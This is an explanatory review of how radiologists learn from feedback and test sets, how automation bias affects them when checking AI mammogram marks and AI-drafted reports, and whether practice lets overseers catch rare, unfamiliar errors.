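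Practice seems to sharpen perception during training. In an abdominal CT study described by Waite and colleagues, consultants and senior residents detected faint lesions better than junior residents did, while all the groups did about equally well on conspicuous ones. Performance varies much less with experience among qualified radiologists. Those who missed the 9 cm breast mass had about as many years of experience as those who noticed it.

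### Following up one's own recalls

One way to improve feedback is to have radiologists do the follow-up imaging for the women they recall, so that they see how each suspicion turned out. Buist and colleagues tested whether radiologists who do more of this follow-up read mammograms better. They compared each radiologist's follow-up work in one year with their screening performance in the next, using 651,671 screening mammograms. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported rates.

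| Own recalls followed up per year | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 81.1% | 6.7% | 2.38 | 0.31 |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% | 2.39 | 0.07 |

Buist and colleagues conclude that radiologists may improve their screening by following up their own recalls. But d′ is practically the same in both rows, so the radiologists who did more follow-up don't appear to have been any better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They found more cancers because they were more willing to recall women. Among 1,000 women, five of them with cancer, they would find about 0.3 more cancers and give 36 more false positives.

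The direction of the shift is also odd, because following up one's own recalls mostly reveals false positives. That should make a radiologist stricter about recalling patients, just as feedback made participants stricter in the experiments with rare targets. Perhaps a few faint shadows that turn out to be cancer make more of an impression than many that turn out to be harmless. Or follow-up may not be the cause, since the radiologists who did more of it also read more mammograms and more often had specialist training. Their patients may also have differed, since these radiologists found 4.5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 3.1 for the others, a bigger gap than the difference in sensitivity can explain.

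Radiologists also can't learn about their misses by following up recalls, because all of the misses are among the women who weren't recalled.

### Audits

An audit can include those women by matching a radiologist's readings to a cancer registry. But one radiologist sees too few cancers in a year to measure sensitivity precisely. Someone who finds 20 out of 25 has a measured sensitivity of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to over 90%. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either way would take about 250 cancers, or ten years at 5,000 readings a year, so the audit would mostly reflect how the radiologist read in earlier years.

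*Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a radiologist has to read 2,770 screening mammograms in a year for 95% confidence that they meet American benchmarks. The average American reader reads 1,777. In the practice where the researchers tried their method, one year of data was enough to show that each radiologist's recall rate was adequate, but not that their cancer detection rate was. With audits, as with everyday feedback, radiologists therefore find out sooner whether they recall too many women than whether they miss too many cancers.

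There is weak evidence that feedback on readings helps. Molins and colleagues found that in the Spanish test, radiologists who received feedback had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for those who didn't. Their sensitivity and specificity were also slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Feedback wasn't assigned at random, and clinics that provide it may be better in other ways.

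AI audits like those in Stockholm and the Netherlands could make feedback much faster, since software can recheck a scan on the day a radiologist reads it. But radiologists would learn only of misses that the software can detect, and hearing about those regularly might lead them to think there are no others.

### Scored test sets

Radiologists see few cancers in routine screening, so test sets include a high proportion of them. The radiologist reads a few dozen mammograms with known outcomes and finds out straight away which they got wrong. In an afternoon, they can read a set with 20 cancers, nearly as many as they would see in a year of screening.

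The best-known scheme is PERFORMS, in which British screening radiologists read sets of difficult mammograms and see how their answers compare with those of experts and colleagues. *Cross-Atlantic differences in reading the same breast screening cases* (Chen, Gale and colleagues, 2011) compared how 16 experienced American radiologists read 40 PERFORMS cases with how 16 British radiologists had read them as part of the scheme. The comparison can't isolate what radiologists learn from the scheme, because British radiologists also read more mammograms a year than Americans and recall fewer women, and the two groups used different displays.

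*Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* tested the effect of immediate answers more directly. Radiologists read a training set with feedback and later a second test set. On the second set, their sensitivity was 11.4% higher and they located 18.7% more of the lesions. They improved most on masses with spiky edges, a typical sign of cancer. They didn't spend significantly longer reading.

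Their specificity, however, was 18.5% lower. Part of this drop looks like the lower threshold that follows a run of cases in which targets are common. But a lower threshold can't explain why the area under the ROC curve fell by 5.4%. A related measure that gives credit for marking the right spot rose by 11%, so the radiologists had apparently become better at locating tumours but worse at telling which women had one. The second set may also have had harder normal cases, since the two sets were different and no control group read both without feedback.

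Geller's *Educational Interventions to Improve Screening* describes the goal of such training as reducing false positives while maintaining or raising sensitivity. By that standard, this training set failed. A screening clinic might not consider it an improvement to recall many more healthy women in order to find slightly more cancers, and it could get the same result by telling its radiologists to recall women on weaker suspicion.

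Training seems to do more for radiologists who are new to a type of scan. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of abbreviated breast MRI (abMRI) interpretation training*, British mammogram readers had one day of training in a shortened form of breast MRI. Their accuracy was within the range published for full-length MRI. Those new to breast MRI were still less accurate than experienced MRI readers, but improved as they worked through the test cases. These readers already knew a lot about breast cancer, so the result is weak evidence of how fast a complete beginner would learn.

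It isn't clear how long any of these gains last. A workshop summary from the National Academies lists this as an open research question for both test sets and mentoring. The gains would also have to persist in the clinic, where cancers are rare and radiologists are no longer told the answers. In the experiment with blood cells, even feedback on every cell didn't improve people's d′, so prompt, accurate feedback doesn't guarantee better perception, at least over a few hundred trials.

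### Finding the diseases that residents haven't seen

Test sets usually give everyone the same cases, although trainees have different gaps in experience. A resident learns from whichever patients happen to come in, and may finish a rotation without seeing some important diseases. Researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York used AI to track which diseases each resident saw every day. The AI identified gaps and suggested suitable teaching cases with more than 90% accuracy, according to Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (2026), which describes their paper in *Academic Radiology*.

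*Using AI to Increase Residents' Exposure to Important Pathologies* (McKee, 2024) describes an earlier trial by the same hospital. Specialists in bone and joint imaging listed 140 diseases and injuries that residents should see and ranked them by priority for each year of training. They also assembled 2,885 teaching cases. The researchers used GPT-4, a language model, to identify what each resident had already seen, and an algorithm then chose three extra cases a day during a four-week rotation. They compared these rotations with 56 earlier ones that had no extra cases.

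The number of different listed conditions that residents saw rose by 114% in their first year of radiology training, 65% in the second and 113% in the third. The number of higher-priority conditions that first-year residents saw more than tripled.

Residents were almost certain to see more of the conditions they had lacked, because they were given three cases a day for four weeks, about 60 in all, chosen to fill those gaps. The more useful result is that this added only a few minutes of teaching a day to their normal work. The trial measured what residents saw but didn't test whether they diagnosed more accurately afterwards.

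A teaching file may be the only place where most radiologists ever see an abnormality that turns up once in 20 years. The file can show them what it looks like and give the answer immediately, which meets Kahneman and Klein's second condition better than clinical work does. But a resident who opens a teaching case knows that it probably contains something unusual, so the resident gets no practice at noticing the abnormality without warning among thousands of scans that don't have it, as clinical work requires.

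## Radiologists checking the output of AI

Radiologists increasingly read scans that an AI system has already analysed. The software may mark suspicious spots, rate the whole scan or write a draft of the report. The radiologist still has to find disease, but now also has to notice when the software is wrong.

Good software very rarely makes its most serious mistake, which is failing to mark a cancer. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, 25 of them with cancer, and the AI marks 90% of cancers. Only two or three mammograms a year, or about one in 2,000, will contain a cancer that the AI didn't mark. Radiologists already miss more cancers than they would if cancer were common, and unmarked cancers are ten times rarer than cancers overall. The software's mistakes may also be unfamiliar to radiologists, because it can overlook a tumour that most of them would see.

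Automation bias means following a machine's advice when one's own reading would have been better. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. The bias can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer that the software didn't mark or to report a harmless spot that it did.

In the best-known early experiment on radiologists, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 of them to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had made up but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Correct suggestions probably improved some ratings, so these gaps overstate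 the harm done by wrong ones.

### Cancers that the AI didn't mark

Real software can mislead experienced readers too. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same ones six weeks later with a commercial system that marked every area it scored at 10 or more out of 100.

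The researchers chose a set of mammograms on which the AI had made many mistakes. It had missed the cancer in 14 and marked healthy tissue in another 14. It was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 showed cancer.

| Mammograms | Measure (median of ten readers) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 with a cancer that the AI missed | Sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 healthy, with a false AI mark | Specificity | 21% | 39% |

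Hall's trade report *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) describes the sensitivity of unaided readers as "32 percent higher", but the difference is 32 percentage points. Sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it, which makes unaided sensitivity 82% higher in relative terms. A typical reader found ten of the 14 cancers without the AI and five or six with it.

The second row of the table shows that readers recalled fewer healthy women with false marks when they used AI, which is surprising because following the marks would have meant recalling more. Taib and colleagues conclude that people can dismiss false marks. The scores next to the marks may also have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI's marks had scores of only 10 and 35. Six of the ten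 readers had marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did so with AI.

Both rows could partly reflect a stricter threshold for recalling women. The change in specificity corresponds to a threshold shift of about half a standard deviation. The same shift would reduce sensitivity from 71% to about 51%, which would explain about 20 of the 32 percentage points lost. The AI's failure to mark these cancers would explain the other 12. The estimate is rough because it uses medians from two different sets of images. Every reader did the round without AI first, so practice or memory may have changed the threshold. A control group that read both rounds without AI would have shown by how much.

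*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish study, found that sensitivity fell by 7% and specificity rose by 28% with AI support. The average time for two people to read a mammogram fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

Taib and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. On mammograms where the AI had missed a cancer, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. They interpret this as reduced search effort, but a 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers found only about half as many of these cancers with AI. The set included only six healthy mammograms that the AI had correctly left unmarked, too few to show whether readers search less whenever they see no marks.

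The AI was wrong on nearly half of the test set, far more often than in a clinic, so the study can't show how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening. The readers also had little experience working with AI. In a clinic, they would see it be right every day and might come to trust it more. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might not notice when a software update makes it worse. Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases.

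### Wrong ratings and false alarms

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another 2026 experiment, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps showing which parts of the image had most influenced the AI. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating how suspicious a mammogram looks.

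When radiologists saw the AI's altered rating before giving their own, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they gave their own rating first, they changed a correct rating towards the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). The second result is stronger evidence of the AI's influence, because radiologists often differ by one category anyway, and some who saw the AI's rating first might have chosen the same wrong rating without it.

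The two figures fell to 18% and 17% with heatmaps, but the radiologists used heatmaps in the last round, and by then they may have become warier of the AI. The two least experienced radiologists followed 42% of the altered ratings that they saw first, compared with 30% for the two most experienced. With two people in each group, the gap could easily reflect individual differences.

Experience seemed to offer more protection against AI errors in a study of aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers viewed brain scans with and without AI, including some on which the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with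 and without AI.

When the AI marks something falsely, an expert can examine that spot and reject the mark, but an expert can catch a finding the AI missed only by searching the whole image as if the AI weren't there. This may be why the experienced readers in the aneurysm study resisted false alarms, while the experienced readers in Britain were much worse at finding cancers that the AI had missed.

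Studies that measure only ratings can underestimate the AI's influence. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents assessed breast images alongside misleading AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly, they still changed their recommendation for the patient's care to follow the AI. They gave a wrong rating but the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations.

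AI can also make people more confident without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked residents why they had revised their first reading after seeing the AI's. Those who changed only their confidence mostly said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. If the resident and the AI have both missed a cancer, this confidence makes a second look less likely.

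### Errors in AI-drafted reports

To check a draft report, a radiologist compares its text with the image. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one qualified radiologist and two residents reported on 20 chest CTs. They started from a standard template for a normal chest for half of the scans, and from a draft report for the other half. The language model GPT-4 had written the drafts from the original radiologists' reports and added one to three errors to half of the drafts.

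The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. Another radiologist checked the finished reports and found an average of 0.38 clinically significant errors with the template and 0.27 with a draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study doesn't report how many of the planted errors the readers caught, but its figures allow a rough estimate. The readers finished 30 draft reports, about 15 of which had at least one planted error. The finished reports contained about eight significant errors of any kind. If all the planted errors were significant, the readers must have corrected about half of them, or nearly three quarters if the faulty drafts averaged two errors each.

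This is encouraging, but three readers are too few to show that drafts are safe. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was real. This made an invented nodule easy to notice, but readers could find a nodule missing from the draft only by looking at the scan. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that makes radiology AI, and one of the four had co-founded it.

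A much larger study, from late 2026, favours AI drafts. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports preliminary results released by Aidoc, which makes the drafting software First Read. Specialists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which radiologists had used the software. They found discrepancies that were probably clinically important in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

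If these results hold up, First Read would prevent about 20 important discrepancies per 1,000 CTs. Aidoc has an interest in the outcome, and the comparison is fair only if the two groups of reports came from similar patients and equally skilled radiologists. Even so, the specialists didn't know which reports had used AI, and the study is far larger than the experiments on automation bias. But it measures only the overall result, so it doesn't show how often radiologists failed to correct a mistake in a draft.

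### How AI can help overall while hiding its own misses

AI can help radiologists find more cancers overall even if automation bias makes them miss more of the cancers it doesn't mark. Suppose that an AI marks 80 of 100 cancers, and that radiologists find 80% of those marked cancers without AI and 95% when they see the marks. For the 20 cancers that the AI misses, the table uses the detection rates from Taib and colleagues, 71% without AI and 39% with it.

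| | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found, of the 80 cancers that the AI marks | 64 | 76 |
| Found, of the 20 cancers that the AI misses | 14 | 8 |
| Total found | 78 | 84 |
| Total missed | 22 | 16 |
| Missed by both the radiologist and the AI | 6 | 12 |

The radiologist finds six more cancers with the AI, even though the number missed by both doubles. In general, an AI that marks a share s of cancers increases the number found if

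s × (gain on marked cancers) > (1 − s) × (loss on unmarked cancers)

With a gain of 15 percentage points on marked cancers and a loss of 32 on unmarked ones, the AI has to mark more than 68% of cancers to help. Better software increases the benefit and leaves fewer cancers unmarked. But radiologists may then trust it more, which would increase the loss on each unmarked cancer.

The cancers a radiologist still misses with the AI are also harder to discover afterwards. If the hospital audited finished readings with the same AI, it could catch 16 of the 22 cancers missed by the radiologist working alone, but only four of the 16 missed by the radiologist working with the AI. Misses would appear to fall from 16 to four, when they actually fell from 22 to 16.

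Before today's AI, American hospitals widely adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit, as Pesapane recounts in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* Pesapane blames the technology, but also how hospitals evaluated it and how radiologists read mammograms with it.

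Newer systems have done much better in trials. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI read the mammograms first and sorted them by risk, and usually only the high-risk ones went to two radiologists instead of one. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports that among 105,934 women, screening with AI found 29% more cancers and reduced the number of readings by 44%, without more false alarms. If having one reader instead of two saves half the work on a mammogram, a 44% reduction means about 88% of the women in the AI group had only one reader.

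MASAI is better evidence than any of the reader experiments about whether AI helps in screening, because its radiologists were reading for real patients at a realistic prevalence. Automation bias evidently didn't cancel out the benefit there. But the 29% increase is in cancers found at screening, which exclude any that both the AI and the radiologist missed, so radiologists may still have caught fewer of the AI's misses than they would have caught alone.

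AI also seems to help less specialised radiologists. Pesapane describes a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* suggests that software that highlights every anomaly could reduce inattentional blindness, in which radiologists miss findings they aren't looking for. Software that detects only lung nodules, though, wouldn't mark a breast mass.

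### How AI alone compares with radiologists

On some tasks, AI is now about as accurate as the radiologists checking it. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-rays in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of reports written by AI alone and 73.3% of those written by radiologists. The reviewers judged that the AI had missed findings in 18.5% of evaluations and the radiologists in 17.8%. False positives were also slightly more common for the AI (11.3% compared with 9.7%).

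*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 screening examinations. The AI alone had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, counting both the cancers found at screening and those that appeared before the next round. The researchers estimate that sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist for a second reading could reduce human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. This estimate comes from past examinations, so it doesn't show how radiologists would behave if the AI had already filtered their work.

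Other software is much weaker. Two of the three systems tested on head CTs in Stockholm found far fewer bleeds than the first human readers, so a hospital can't assume that good results on one kind of scan apply to another.

When a radiologist and an AI are equally accurate on a yes-or-no question, each is right in half of the cases where they disagree. Overruling the AI every time would therefore be no better than accepting its answer every time. The radiologist improves the result only by recognising when to overrule the AI, which is a different skill from reading scans accurately.

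Britain is testing whether AI can replace the second of the two people who read each mammogram. The trial will include 700,000 women at 30 screening sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). If the remaining reader works without seeing the AI's answer, automation bias can't affect that reader's first opinion, but it could still affect how disagreements with the AI are resolved.

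In ordinary screening, such sorting would make cancer only slightly less rare among the mammograms that radiologists read. Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), calculates that if AI removed half of the mammograms from a population in which 0.4% of women have cancer, the prevalence among the rest would rise to just 0.8%.

### Reading before seeing the AI's answer

Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before opening the AI's output. This is sensible, but Pesapane's own experiment offers only weak evidence for it. Radiologists who had already given a rating went along with the altered one 34% of the time, compared with 36% for those who saw the altered rating first.

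Kunar tested the idea in 2022 with 20 volunteers, who had no medical background but had learned to recognise cancers on mammograms. They viewed 1,000 mammograms with prompts from the start and 1,000 on which they had to answer before seeing any prompt. Of the 100 cancers in each set, 60 had a prompt in the right place, 20 had one in the wrong place and 20 had none. The volunteers missed 29% of cancers when they saw the prompts from the start and 21% when they answered first, with no significant difference in false positives.

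The improvement came from cancers with a prompt in the wrong place. Answering first made no significant difference for cancers without a prompt, which the British readers often missed when using AI. When the prompt was right, the volunteers who answered first missed 11% of cancers instead of 6%. They may have been reluctant to change their minds.

Even the improvement for misplaced prompts is doubtful. The volunteers reported only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. Someone who had overlooked the cancer and then believed a prompt on healthy tissue would therefore get credit for finding it. Kunar thinks people sometimes did trust the prompts this way, since their second look took only half a second on average. In that case, a hospital would recall the woman, but doctors might examine the wrong part of her breast.

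Reading the image before seeing the AI's output could also make people less careful. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers searched less of the image when they knew prompts would follow. The first reading then differs from the one the radiologist would have done without AI.

Another possibility is to let people decide whether to see the prompts. In Kunar's other experiment, volunteers chose to see them for only 34% of mammograms. They had fewer false positives than when prompts appeared automatically (17% compared with 30%) but missed more cancers (32% compared with 26%). Optional prompts can't replace a second reader if people usually choose not to see them.

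### What the software shows

The wording of prompts also matters. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports four experiments that tested text messages shown beside mammograms, each with 36 to 39 student volunteers. Ten percent of the mammograms contained cancer, and the message was right two thirds of the time. In two experiments, only suspicious mammograms had a message, which read either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". In the other two, every mammogram had a message, and the rest were labelled "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

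Volunteers missed the fewest cancers when the software labeled suspicious mammograms "Cancer Present" and left the others unlabeled. They relied on the software more when it labeled every mammogram, perhaps because an explicit "Cancer Absent" is more reassuring than no message. False positives didn't differ significantly between the four designs.

People relied less on the cautious message "Cancer Likely" than on "Cancer Present", but they were also worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue when they saw it. Reducing reliance on AI therefore doesn't necessarily reduce misses, since people may also ignore the AI when it is right. The experiments had no condition without messages. The result also needs testing on radiologists, who would see cancer much less often.

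Taib and colleagues recommend setting the AI's threshold to minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also want to avoid adding marks, since readers took 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds on those with none. These aims conflict unless the software changes, because lowering the threshold adds marks.

Heatmaps can help a radiologist reject a wrong AI rating by showing that it was based on harmless tissue. Pesapane cautions that heatmaps show where the AI found something suspicious but not why, and that they can make a wrong answer more convincing. They probably help less when the AI misses a cancer, because the heatmap then draws attention to other parts of the breast.

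Software could also warn radiologists when its own answer is unreliable. Researchers presented such a system for mammograms at a radiology conference in December 2026. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a sensitivity of 93% and that 94.6% of the women classed as healthy really were. The second figure would be poor in ordinary screening, where about 99.5% of the women screened are healthy, so the test set must have contained a much higher proportion of cancers. Such warnings will miss cases in which the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

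Radiologists' incentives may matter as much as the display. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch argues that people are less prone to automation bias when they feel accountable for their decisions. But in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), Bettelheim reports research finding that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, a radiologist who suspects the AI is wrong would have a legal reason to go along with it.

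## Does perception trained by feedback have a ceiling for rare, unfamiliar errors?

An obvious way to help radiologists catch an AI's mistakes is to give them more practice at reading scans. One argument holds that this can't work, because practice has a ceiling, a level of performance that more practice with the same kind of feedback doesn't raise. The argument has four premises:

1. Feedback improves people's perception of the kinds of case it covers.
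2. Rare, unfamiliar errors supply almost no feedback.
3. Skill on familiar cases transfers poorly to unfamiliar ones.
4. Someone who oversees a mostly reliable system has to catch errors that are rare and unfamiliar.

If all four are true, a person could read thousands more ordinary cases and still not reliably catch the errors that an overseer is there to catch. Different practice, or a different way of dividing up the work, might still help.

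### How much people learn from feedback alone

People with no medical training can learn to recognise some cancers just by finding out whether they were right. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, had 14 such people judge whether mammograms showed cancer. ("Deep learning" here refers to learning by people.) They heard a sound after each correct answer, but nobody told them what to look for. They practised until their d′ had stayed at 1.35 or more for three blocks of 48 mammograms, and then did much better than chance on mammograms that hadn't appeared in training. But the cancers in both training and test were conspicuous and of the same two common types, masses and specks of calcium.

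Subtler signs are harder to teach. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023) describes nine training sessions in which 15 volunteers were told only whether each mammogram counted as normal or abnormal. Some of the abnormal ones contained no visible tumour. In tests that showed each mammogram for half a second, the volunteers' average d′ rose from 0.27 before training to 0.38 after it, but the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.077). After 7 to 10 days without practice, the average was back to 0.26. Nine volunteers who had improved during training showed a significant gain on the test, but they also lost most of it after the break.

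Feedback had a longer-lasting effect on the volunteers' willingness to report abnormalities than on their ability to see them. Training lowered their threshold for calling a mammogram abnormal (c fell from −0.04 to −0.36), and most of that shift remained at the final test (−0.28).

This result is a reason to doubt that feedback always improves perception. So is the experiment in which feedback on every blood cell left d′ unchanged. But these doubts don't help the overseer, because if feedback teaches less than the first premise claims, more practice is even less likely to make anyone dependable.

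### Supplying the missing feedback

The second premise is true of ordinary clinical work, where radiologists seldom hear about their misses. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that researchers have the same problem, because a patient with a missed cancer may never return to the clinic.

Hospitals could give radiologists feedback on their misses by planting cases with known answers. Airports already insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell screeners whether they spotted them. A clinic could add 50 mammograms with known cancers to a radiologist's work each year. If the radiologist missed 30% of them, as radiologists did with the test cases in the Boston clinic, software could point out each of the 15 misses within seconds.

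Pooling cases across hospitals would help with findings that are too rare for any one radiologist to learn from. If 200 radiologists together read a million scans a year, about ten of those scans will show a finding that appears on one scan in 100,000, and all 200 radiologists could study those ten in a shared collection.

However, the collection can contain only errors that someone has already caught. If all 200 radiologists overlook the finding and no patient's later history reveals it, nobody will know to plant it. With planted cases, the second premise is therefore false of rare errors in general, but still true of errors that nobody has discovered.

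### Training on some knives and testing on others

The most direct test of whether practice carries over to unfamiliar targets comes from airport security. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues asked 16 young adults to search X-rays of cluttered bags for knives. Each session had 300 bags, 60 of which contained a knife, and participants got feedback after every bag. Each participant searched for the same four knives for four sessions, then for four knives of different shapes in the fifth.

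| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session (new knives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives found | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| False positives | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Knives that participants looked at directly | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Knives found, of those they looked at | 77% | 89% | 85% |

Participants found the new knives less often and more slowly than the ones they had practised on, but they still did better than in their first session. Practice had raised their recognition of knives they looked at by 12 percentage points, and they kept eight of those points with the new knives. McCarley and colleagues describe the recognition skills as "largely generalized". This counts against the third premise if "poorly" means that little of the skill transfers.

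The test of transfer was easy, however. The new targets were still knives, and the researchers had warned participants that they would look different. An overseer gets no such warning, and the next error may differ from familiar ones far more than one knife differs from another. The researchers also used the same 89 bags as backgrounds in all five sessions, so each bag appeared about 17 times. Some of the transfer may have come from familiarity with the other items in those bags, such as hair dryers and pill bottles.

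The table also shows a limit that has little to do with unfamiliar shapes. Practice made participants better at recognising a knife once they looked at it, but no more likely to look at it. In the fourth session, their eyes never landed on or near 34% of the knives, and they missed 39% of those. If more practice had taught them to recognise every knife they looked at but left their search unchanged, they would still have missed about 13% of the knives (0.34 × 0.39). Nothing in the results suggests that their search was about to improve, but four sessions are too few to show that it never would have.

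McCarley and colleagues recommend training screeners on the most varied targets possible. Kramer told the Illinois News Bureau that this matters more as terrorists become more creative. Such training still relies on feedback, so even on the researchers' interpretation, the ceiling depends partly on which cases the trainer chooses.

### Whether radiologists see better in general

Knives of a new shape are only slightly unfamiliar, but researchers have also tested radiologists on pictures that have nothing to do with medicine. Nodine and Krupinski (1998), in *Perceptual skill, radiology expertise, and visual test performance with NINA and WALDO*, tracked the gaze of radiologists and laypeople as they searched a picture for the hidden word NINA or for Waldo. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how well they found the targets, and the radiologists took longer to look at them.

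This result shows that reading X-rays doesn't make someone generally good at finding things, and people often cite it as evidence that radiologists' skill is narrow. But we can learn little from it about how well they spot an unfamiliar finding in a familiar kind of scan. A radiologist's knowledge of anatomy is no use in a drawing of a crowd, whereas a rare tumour appears in a lung or breast that otherwise looks familiar.

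Fingerprint examiners provide a closer comparison, because researchers can change the target and its surroundings separately. In *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search* (Robson, Tangen and Searston, 2021), 44 examiners and 44 novices of similar age and education searched for a small fragment in a larger fingerprint. The examiners were more efficient than the novices when the print was intact, but not when it was scrambled. They also had an advantage only with fragments that examiners consider useful for telling prints apart, and not with smudges or unremarkable ridges.

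If radiologists are similar, they are good at noticing a new abnormality in familiar anatomy only when it involves features they have learned to use. This fits the earlier experiment in which fingerprint analysts were less likely than novices to notice a gorilla made of thickened ridges, a feature analysts learn to disregard.

More recent evidence suggests that some of radiologists' perceptual skill does generalise beyond the domain they trained in. In *An expert advantage in detecting unfamiliar visual signals in noise* (2020), radiologists and novices looked for faint textures, unlike any medical image, hidden in visual noise. The radiologists did better in every condition, and they kept their lead over two days even though both groups improved with practice.

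But there were only ten radiologists, and they may have been unusually good at seeing faint patterns before they chose the profession. *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions* (Wincza, Hartley and colleagues, 2025) found that experts in medical images were less susceptible to certain illusions than other people. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists less susceptible to visual illusions*, radiography students were about as susceptible as psychology students, so the difference probably comes from training or work rather than from who enters the field. People who are better at seeing such patterns might still be more likely to stay in it.

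The findings may not conflict. Years of reading scans could make people more sensitive to faint patterns without making them better at searching a cluttered picture or recognising an object they have never seen. An overseer would then have an advantage with faint errors, but not necessarily with unexpected ones that are plain to see, like the gorilla in the lung scan.

### Sensing that something is wrong

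Experts might also be able to detect abnormality in general, by noticing that a scan looks wrong before they know why. Radiologists often report this impression, which researchers call the "gist" of a scan. Evans, Haygood and colleagues tested it in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (2016) by showing radiologists a mammogram of one breast for half a second. The radiologists rated how abnormal it looked and marked where they thought the abnormality was.

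Their d′ for telling breasts with cancer from normal ones was 1.16, although they located the cancers no better than chance. They could also distinguish normal breasts from the healthy-looking breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one (d′ = 0.59). Even tumour-free patches about an eighth of the size of a breast gave a d′ of 0.33–0.40. The result for the opposite breast probably didn't come from a quick judgement of density, which is a risk factor for cancer, because the abnormality ratings had almost no correlation with other radiologists' ratings of density.

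*Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) repeated the test with 23 radiologists and added mammograms from women who developed cancer later. The median area under the ROC curve was 0.81 for breasts with a current cancer, 0.65 for the opposite breast, and about 0.56 for earlier mammograms with no visible sign of the later cancer. On these earlier mammograms, 20 of the 23 radiologists scored above 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so the effect is probably real but tiny.

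The impression is too weak to use alone. With a d′ of 0.59, a radiologist who recalled 10% of healthy women would recall only about a quarter of women with cancer in the breast not shown. *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* found that 39 radiologists were inconsistent from one viewing to the next and agreed poorly with one another (a correlation of 0.31, where 1 would be perfect agreement). But *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* reports that first impressions add information to a detailed reading by a person or a machine.

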